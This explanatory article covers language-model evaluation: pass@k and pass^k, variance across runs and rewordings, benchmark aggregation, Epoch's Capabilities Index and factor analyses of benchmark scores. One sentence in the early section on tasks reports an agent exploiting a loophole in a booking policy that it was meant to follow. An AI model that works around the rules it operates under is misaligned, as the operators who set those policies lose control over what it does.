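# Task-level reliability and aggregate capability in the evaluation of language models

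## What an average score leaves out

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text and, in most current versions, to images. Developers, buyers and regulators judge these models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems with rules for marking the answers. The published result is usually an average, such as "70% solved". Such an average is an aggregate capability score, a single number that summarises a model's results over many problems or benchmarks. Task-level reliability, by contrast, is how consistently a model solves the same problem when it is repeated or reworded.

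Average scores and task-level reliability can differ widely, even for the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short problems that most people can solve in a minute or so, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right at a single attempt. The problems come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter measure credits a group only if the model gets all four variants right four times each. On that measure, the same five models averaged about 86%, a figure that could not have been calculated from their single-attempt scores. The Google researchers chose problems that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these results describe performance on known weak spots more than in everyday use.

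### Tasks, runs and agents

A task is a single test problem with set inputs and a criterion for success. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this a "trial". A grader, which may be a script, another model or a person, marks each run as a success or a failure, and a flawed grader can give the wrong mark. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 formally failed, although it had found a loophole in the booking policy that left the customer better off.

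Many tasks require an agent, which is a model that acts in steps through tools, for instance by searching files, running code or changing a booking. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and runs it in a loop. An agent's score measures the model and scaffold together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the issues in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other.

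The same agent can also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A model writes its output in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. An operator can switch off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but tiny numerical differences in the computation remain and can still change which token is chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on one task, a change to the Paginator class of the web framework Django. The two outputs match for 93 tokens. Then one run continues with a plan to search for the class, searches a single assumed file and puts its patch in the wrong place. The other continues with a plan to check the source code, searches a whole directory, finds the right spot and passes.

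We can therefore define a model's success probability on a task as the chance that it succeeds in a single run. We cannot observe this probability directly, but we can estimate it from repeated runs, since one run alone gives a very poor estimate.

### Ceiling and floor

Three measures turn success probabilities into scores. Pass@1 is the average share of single runs that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which makes it a measure of the capability ceiling. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed, the reliability floor. For one task with success probability $p$, and runs that do not influence one another,

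$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

At $p = 75\%$ and three runs, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average of these values over its tasks. (Evaluators who have only a handful of runs per task need slightly different formulas to estimate it without bias.)

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, comes from research on code generation, where *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave an unbiased way to estimate it. It suits a programmer with automatic tests, who can throw away nine bad programs and keep the tenth, but not a customer on the phone to an airline, who has no such way to discard failures. For work of that sort, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, in *τ-bench*. Their benchmark has an agent act as a service clerk who must follow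 company policy while talking to a simulated customer. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. The two measures are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of long agent tasks, quotes the 25% as "pass@8", which could never be lower than the 61% success rate for single runs.

### Two models with the same average

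Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Model A always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. Model B has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 70%.

If each task is run four times, model A solves the same 70 tasks every time and never solves the others, so its pass@4 (the share of tasks solved at least once) and its pass^4 (the share solved every time) are both 70%. Model B fails a given task all four times with probability $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, so its pass@4 is about 99%. It succeeds all four times with probability $0.7^4 = 0.2401$, so its pass^4 is about 24%.

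| Runs per task (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model A, pass^k | Model B, pass@k | Model B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 91% | 49% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 99.2% | 24.0% |
| 8 | 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | 5.8% |

Over the 400 runs, each model should fail about 120 times. Model A's failures all fall on 30 tasks, while model B's are spread over about 76. An evaluator who goes through the benchmark once cannot tell the models apart. A second pass helps a good deal, because model A will solve 70 tasks both times and model B only about 49.

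Which model is better depends on what the user can do about a failure. A programmer whose test suite checks every attempt is better off with model B, because it will solve nearly every task within a few retries, whereas model A never solves 30 of them. A company that wants to automate refunds is better off with model A, provided it can recognise in advance the 30 kinds of request that the model always fails. The company can then send those to staff and let the model handle the rest unattended. It couldn't make such a list for model B, which would handle only about a quarter of the request types correctly four times in a row. For someone who will pose one random task once and can't check the answer, the two models are equally good.

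Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers there sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the general case for model A by arguing that targeted mitigation is possible when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, but not when they vary from run to run. That is too strong where outputs are easy to check, because a retry is also a mitigation, but it holds for most unattended work. The Princeton researchers therefore distinguish automation from augmentation, in which a person reviews the output. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not good enough to replace the review. Consistency can even be a fault in some uses, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, give the example of a creative writing assistant that produces the same story every time.

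Model A's 30 failures are worth checking before anyone plans around them. Anthropic advises that when a current top model scores 0% on a task over many runs, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken, for example because its grader requires a file path that isn't in the instructions.

Real agents fall between these two extremes. If a model's average success probability is $\bar p$, its pass^k is at most $\bar p$, because succeeding k times is never more likely than succeeding once, and at least $\bar p^k$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives this lower limit for runs whose success probability varies with some shared condition, and the identity of the task is one such condition. The limit holds because easy tasks raise the average of $p^k$ by more than hard tasks lower it. Model A is at the upper limit and model B is at the lower one. Devstral-2 has a pass@1 of 63.5%,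 so its pass^5 had to be between 10% and 63.5%, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 49.1%. Its pass@5 could have been anything from 63.5% to 99.4% and was 76.2%. Devstral-2 in that scaffold is therefore more like model A than model B, which can't be inferred from the 63.5% alone. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks could have been anything from 2% to 61%, so its 25% puts it nearer the middle.

### Four sources of variation

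Results vary between runs, between wordings, between tasks of one kind and between kinds of task.

Even the total score varies between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups, unchanged, ten times on all 500 issues, and the best and worst totals differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Results on single tasks vary more, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others in the total.

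A dependable agent should do the same thing whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Most of the models tested in that paper coped well with simulated server crashes and timeouts, but their performance dropped substantially when the instructions were rephrased. The second result is more worrying because users phrase the same request in different ways.

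Models can fail one task far more often than others of the same kind, for no reason that a person would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* groups closely related prompts into families, each testing one skill at about the same difficulty. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three prompts had 11 failures in 324 runs combined. The paper reports that a manual check of the family found its logic consistent and its answers unambiguous.

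The differences can be larger still between kinds of task. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Fable 5.2 have nearly the same pass@1 on that benchmark, 92.5% and 93.4%. On the strict count of four prompts and four runs each, Gemini 4 Hydrogen succeeded on 93% of the families in mathematics and symbol manipulation but on 48% of those in vision; for Claude Fable 5.2 the figures were 83% and 62%. These categories hold only 40 and 51 families, which is too few to rank the two models reliably within either one, but enough to show that Gemini 4 Hydrogen did much worse in vision than in mathematics and symbol manipulation.

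An average mixes all four. NIST's *New Report* (2026) has a real example similar to models A and B, but it compares two sets of questions instead of two models. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions that ask whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Most benchmarks show some of both patterns. In the data of Kelly and colleagues, about half of the shortfall on the strict count came from prompts that a model never got right in six runs, and the other half came from prompts that it got right some of the time.

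How much each source contributes depends on the set-up and on how the analysis divides up the variation. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes most of the variation in its results to the difficulty of items and to how well particular systems suit particular benchmarks and items, and only about 1% to repetition. That 1% appears to cover only cases where the scores of a whole rerun shift up or down together. If one answer changed from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the analysis would count those changes in the roughly 25% of variation it leaves unexplained, so the 1% figure is not evidence that single answers are stable.

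More testing solves part of the problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more items, wordings and runs shrinks the error that comes from choosing them, but adding runs does not reduce the effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method. More testing therefore makes the average steadier, but someone who needs to know about one particular task, such as the refunds an agent will handle every day, learns little more from it.

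Some single scores give the share of tasks solved, while others give a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Anyone who means to act on either kind of score has to settle three questions. What can they predict from it about a particular task? When is it safe to assume that a model that does well on some tasks will do equally well on others? Which results should an evaluator report to whom, given that a programmer with a test suite and a company with a refund desk need different ones?

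## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Developers and buyers usually judge a model by combining several benchmarks, and the combined score depends on how much each benchmark counts. If model X scores 90 in coding, 80 in mathematics and 40 in reading diagrams, while model Y scores 70, 70 and 75, which model ranks higher depends on the weight given to each benchmark.

| Weights in % (coding / mathematics / diagrams) | Model X | Model Y |
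|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 75.0 | 71.3 |

Equal weights favour Y, and weights of 40/40/20 favour X. If coding and mathematics have equal weights, the ranking reverses when diagrams count for 30%. In the last row, the coding benchmark is split into two halves of similar difficulty and the four scores are averaged equally. The models' answers are the same, but coding now counts double, so X overtakes Y. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that their much more elaborate index has the same weakness, because it also uses whole-benchmark scores as input.

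No set of weights is right for everyone. Someone who needs a model to read diagrams should pick Y, whatever the averages are. The plain average is also fair only if every model has been tested on every benchmark, which is rare. And a benchmark on which all models score near 100% adds nearly the same amount to each model's total, so it does little to distinguish them.

### Taking the weights from the scores

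An analyst can let the scores themselves determine the weights. Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't swamp the rest, and then looks for the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes a model's general score as

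$$G(m)=\sum_{j=1}^{K} z_{mj}\,v_j,$$

where $z_{mj}$ is the rescaled score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$, $v_j$ is the weight of that benchmark and $K$ is the number of benchmarks. Studies usually report the share of all variation that this one sum captures. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at $r$, the share is $(1+(K-1)r)/K$, so ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 give 73%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of stating that the benchmarks correlate.

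The weights are often nearly equal. In Krakauer's set of five benchmarks they range from 0.44 to 0.46, so the combined score is effectively a plain average of the rescaled scores. A benchmark gets a lower weight when its scores correlate less with those of the others. In the example above, diagrams would probably count for less than coding and mathematics. That makes sense in a summary of what the benchmarks have in common, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs a model to read diagrams.

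Factor analysis adds an assumption, namely that each score consists of skills shared with other benchmarks plus a remainder peculiar to that benchmark. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, use a model of this form:

$$z_{mb}=\sum_{c}\lambda_{bc}\,\theta_{mc}+\varepsilon_{mb}.$$

Here $\theta_{mc}$ is the amount of skill $c$ that model $m$ has, $\lambda_{bc}$ (the loading) is how strongly benchmark $b$ draws on that skill, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is the remainder. With one shared skill, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so three benchmarks that correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 must have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The squares of these loadings, 81%, 64% and 49%, are the shares of each benchmark's variation that come from the shared skill, and they average 65%. Principal component analysis of the same correlations gives a first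 component with 76% of the variation, because it also includes some variation specific to each benchmark. Published percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that it could compare models that had never taken the same tests. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. In the ECI, whole benchmarks take the place of exam questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

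$$E_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[\alpha_b\,(D_b-C_m)\right]}.$$

Here $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is its slope, and $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is the ECI. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

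The equation can also be solved for capability. A score $s$ on benchmark $b$ implies a capability of $D_b+\ln\!\big(s/(1-s)\big)/\alpha_b$, so a model whose only known score is 59% on WeirdML and another whose only known score is 72% on ARC-AGI would both be rated at about 150. The difficulties and slopes aren't known beforehand, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks to each other.

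Epoch AI's index combines scores on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The scores come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and model developers, who may publish only their better results. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Epoch excludes ratings that have no maximum, such as those based on head-to-head votes, and does not use release date, developer or computing power when fitting the index. The 2025 version minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, using 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The current version is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. Epoch publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval.

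Benchmark scores alone do not determine the capability scale. If Epoch added ten to every capability and every difficulty, or doubled them all and halved every slope, the expected scores would not change. Epoch therefore arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values have no uncertainty in the index, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Ho and colleagues had instead fixed the scale using an old benchmark, WinoGrande, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale.

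An item response model also weights benchmarks, but implicitly. In the textbook form, two language models tested on the same benchmarks are ranked by their total scores, with each benchmark weighted by its slope, a measure of how sharply it separates models. If coding and mathematics had slopes of 0.2 and diagrams a slope of 0.1, the weights would be 40/40/20 and X would rank above Y. Difficulty would affect the comparison only if the two models had been tested on different benchmarks. Epoch's version also gives noisy benchmarks less weight, but the weights still depend on how sharply a benchmark separates models, not on how useful the skill is.

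Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere. In the middle of each benchmark's range, five ECI points correspond to about ten percentage points on WeirdML and more than twenty on ARC-AGI.

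### Evidence for one dominant dimension

Success in mathematics is strongly correlated with success in coding, which supports summarizing a model's capability in a single number. Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the distances between them. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on a second about 80% of the time within a category and about 75% of the time between categories, a surprisingly small difference.

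Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the benchmark scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three captured about 97%. They interpret these three components as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within a family of similarly built models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict fairly accurately how GPT-4 would do on benchmarks for agents. So a few numbers from simple tests can forecast the average score on a more complicated one.

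Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They hid known scores, predicted them from the rest and compared the results for different numbers of dimensions. Two dimensions gave the smallest error. All 133 benchmarks contribute to the first dimension in the same direction. The second separates benchmarks on long documents and coding from those on web research and competition mathematics. With half of a model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but not to choose between two models that differ by three points, because half of the predictions miss by more than 4.6 points.

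Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of benchmark scores captures about half of the variation, the second is on the border of statistical significance, and the others look like noise. The second component is high for models that do well at operating computers and at office tasks but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 had the lowest. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in the errors of their index, which predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software issues and too high a score for several Claude models on locating photographs. The two analyses use essentially the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence.

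Epoch gives two possible reasons why the first component dominates. There may be one underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. The difference matters for a task that no developer has worked on, because only the first explanation gives a reason to expect a strong model to be good at it. Epoch counts the second component as weak evidence for many separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics.

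### One factor, three or eight

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain it. The first factor studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos list as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the average correlation between their tests was 0.73. Later papers differ on how much that factor explains. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85% and Krakauer gives 66%. The higher figure may come from an earlier analysis, because Ruan and colleagues cite it for work by Ilić alone.

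One factor and three factors can both be fair descriptions of the same models if the three are correlated. The number an analyst reports depends heavily on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks in 2025 and kept eight factors. Their rule admitted any factor that accounted for more variation than a single benchmark would, and they also aimed to explain 85% of the variation. Parallel analysis is stricter, because it keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the factors found in random data of the same size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to 156 models on 10 benchmarks and kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

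The choice of tasks matters too. The 44 tasks of Maimon and colleagues include summaries, legal texts and ethical judgement, a wider range than most leaderboards cover. The researchers' factors also group tasks differently from the usual labels. Two question-answering benchmarks, GPQA and TriviaQA, fell under different factors because one requires derivations in physics and the other finding evidence in text, while a benchmark for summaries shared a factor with one for mathematics. The researchers therefore argue that a plain average hides a model's real strengths and weaknesses. The names of the eight skills are less reliable than the groups, since language models proposed them from descriptions of the tasks and the researchers then revised them.

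Zhu's August 2026 study is the most careful of the newer ones because Zhu compared two tests and fixed most of the criteria in advance. It covers twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, and 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, so by that test the work benchmarks measure nothing distinct from the academic ones. Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but statistically clear, and a similar gain appeared for the eight academic benchmarks. The gain disappeared when Zhu predicted the scores with decision-tree methods instead of linear ones, which fitted best.

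The two tests can disagree because a second factor passes the first only if it is larger than chance would produce with just 96 rows, whereas extra factors improve a prediction if they carry any useful information. The prediction test is more relevant to someone choosing a model. It suggests that one number captures most of the information published scores contain about another benchmark, and that a few more numbers help a little.

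Some of the dominant factor is simply the size or age of the models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large public leaderboard and concluded that the factor largely stands in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Most leading developers no longer publish that number, so Zhu used the release date, which accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no fall at all. Newer models really are better, so this doesn't make the factor an illusion. It does mean that a good part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. (Other researchers have given up on extracting abilities from scores, and the *ADELE technical blog* makes the case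 for defining the abilities in advance, so that one can match them to the demands of an unseen task.)

### Why the correlation shrinks among similar models

Buyers usually choose among the best few current models. Benchmark scores can be much less correlated among these models than across models released years apart, such as in 2023 and 2026, even when the benchmarks are the same.

Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general ability and a specific skill that has no connection with the other benchmark. The correlation between two such benchmarks is then

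$$r=\frac{\text{variance of general ability}}{\text{variance of general ability}+\text{variance of specific skill}}.$$

General ability varies a great deal across models of all ages and sizes. If its variance is 9 and the variance of the skills specific to each benchmark is 1, the correlation between scores on two benchmarks is 9/10 = 0.9. Frontier models have nearly the same general ability, but their specific skills may differ as much as ever. With variances of 0.5 and 1, the correlation is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. If general ability and specific skills are both normally distributed, the model that wins on the first benchmark in a comparison of two also wins on the second 86% of the time across all models, but only 61% of the time among frontier models, which isn't much better than chance.

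Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of the benchmarks, the time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Zhu therefore advises buyers to compare models released around the same time.

Krakauer's study may contain a real case of models specialising. Over four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those of the following months, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Krakauer suggests that the models had begun to specialise. The same fall would occur if the models had a narrower range of general ability, or if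 their scores were so close to the maximum that the remaining differences were mostly noise. The last group contains only four models, too few to tell these explanations apart, and Krakauer presents the result as provisional.

### Agreement between models and consistency within one

Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks across models would not show how consistently any one model solves the same tasks. In the earlier example, models A and B both solve 70% of tasks on average, but A always solves the same 70 tasks, while B has a 70% chance on each task. Suppose ten models like B have chances ranging from 50% to 95%, and each model's chance is the same on every benchmark. Over many runs, their averages on any two benchmarks would correlate at 1.0, but nobody could predict which tasks a given model would solve on its next attempt. Ten models like A with the same averages would produce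 the same correlation, factor and index. Every method described so far starts from benchmark averages, so none of them can distinguish the two groups.

The ECI also doesn't determine how reliably a model solves individual tasks. An index of 150 implies an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI. The chance of solving a randomly chosen task four times in a row, pass^4, could then be anything from 27%, if the model has a 72% chance of solving each task, to 72%, if it always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest.

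Correlations also don't measure how high the scores are. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on diagrams than on coding, the two benchmarks would correlate perfectly, but a model that scored 95% on coding would still fail nearly half of the diagrams. The ECI handles this better because it assigns each benchmark its own difficulty and so predicts the lower score. But it can't do this for tasks outside the index, such as a company's own refund requests.

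### A scale without a natural unit

Epoch AI states that ECI values are meaningful only when comparing models, but it treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an online forum, disputes this. It argues that the distances come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve turns scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% into equal steps of one unit. The cumulative bell curve, another standard choice in item response theory, turns them into steps of about 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49. It is often impossible to tell from benchmark scores alone which curve is right.

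This choice changes little, as the essay concedes, because the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models. Its more serious objection is to the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. People also design new benchmarks to separate the current leaders, so a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

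The ECI is closely related to time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability $C$ on their original scale predicts its time horizon quite well through the formula $e^{3.69C-4.58}$. The best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, which according to the formula multiplies the time horizon by more than seven every year. The same progress is therefore linear on the capability scale but exponential in time horizon, and the scores don't determine which of the two measures should be called "capability".

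Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* justifies the index by its uses, which include comparing models that share no benchmarks, tracking trends over longer periods than any one benchmark lasts, and detecting possible changes in the pace of progress. The objection does not affect these uses equally. Ranking two models requires only the order of their scores, not the unit. Predicting a benchmark score from the index does not depend on the unit either, because the same curve that created the distances converts them back, and anyone can check the prediction against real results. Ho and colleagues report that their fit explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, although the fit had already used those scores.

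A claim that progress has accelerated assumes that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. METR's time horizons, which use a separate set of tasks, also began to grow faster in 2024, but according to the essay, both measures could share the same distortion. Their agreement makes a change that year more likely, but neither measure can establish how large it was in any unit that matters outside the tests.

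## Measuring consistency across repeated runs and rewordings

Benchmark averages don't show how consistently a model solves a task. To measure consistency, an evaluator runs the original task and reworded versions of it several times each and counts the successes.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a few runs

Suppose a model attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times. Yao and colleagues estimate pass@k and pass^k as

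$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$, and it is zero if $k$ is larger than $n$. Pass^k is therefore the share of possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one success.

If a model succeeds on five of six runs of a task, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. Only one run failed, so every pick contains a success and pass@4 is 100%. Five of the 15 picks contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%.

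| Successes in six runs | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power, instead of using the formula, gives 48%. The results of this shortcut are too high on average because six runs give only a rough estimate of the model's true success probability. For a model whose true probability is 5/6, the correct value is 48%. Over many six-run tests of that model, the formula's results average 48%, while the shortcut's average about 57%. The formula's result for any single task is still very coarse, as the table shows, so it is useful mainly as an average over many tasks.

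Yao and colleagues combined repetition with a little rewording when they introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. They ran the agent at temperature zero and the model playing the customer at temperature one. The customer's instructions stayed the same, but the conversation could differ each time. To find faulty instructions, they also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with few or no successes. When they read 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they still traced four to a typo or an ambiguity in the task.

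### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Running one prompt many times overstates how consistent a model will be for users who each phrase the request differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They had a language model reword benchmark questions, threw out near copies and had other models check that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with that check on 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed.

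In one experiment, four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings each, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, pairs of answers disagreed (one right, one wrong) more often when the wordings differed than when they were the same. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

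Using a different wording for each of five attempts, instead of repeating one wording, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A user who can recognise a bad answer is therefore more likely to get a good one by rephrasing the question than by repeating it.

Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs of models whose averages differed by at most two points. In about half of the pairs, one model more often succeeded on at least one of five wordings, and the other more often succeeded on all five. Such reversals are less surprising when averages are close. For two attempts, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes always sum to twice the average, because $1-(1-a)^2+a^2=2a$. If two models have exactly the same average, the one that leads on the first measure must therefore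 trail on the second by the same amount. The size of the gaps is more informative, and only 11 of the 118 pairs differed by more than two points in both directions. The most extreme case was two older models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the exam questions of MMLU. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one success was enough.

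Rewording a problem keeps the question and its answer the same, but researchers have also varied the problems themselves, partly to catch models that have memorised an answer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes benchmarks that use new numbers, swap in irrelevant details or exchange what is given for what is asked. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used natural variations of simple problems for the same purpose.

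### How Google built a test from families of prompts

Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of short, easy problems described at the start, combines variants with repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts in which newly released models made elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts, sorted them into 23 narrow skills and wrote new prompts, called seeds, that no model could have seen in training. Each seed had to test one skill, be easy to explain and require no expertise, and failing it had to look absurd for such a capable model. Five models then attempted each seed four times, and the 321 seeds that caused at least one error were kept.

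The researchers then wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once in four runs. They completed 315 families of five prompts.

Four people attempted each seed on their own, with pen and paper or a blank text file but no calculator, search engine or AI. They got 80.3% of the 1,260 answers right and took a median of 1.5 minutes. The researchers dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three of the four people had solved. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251, nearly half, because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had drifted from the original task. This suggests that even simple test problems are hard to write cleanly. The researchers then cut one variant from each family, either one that the audit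 had flagged or the one that was easiest for models. This left 136 families of four prompts, 544 in all, of which 316 include an image.

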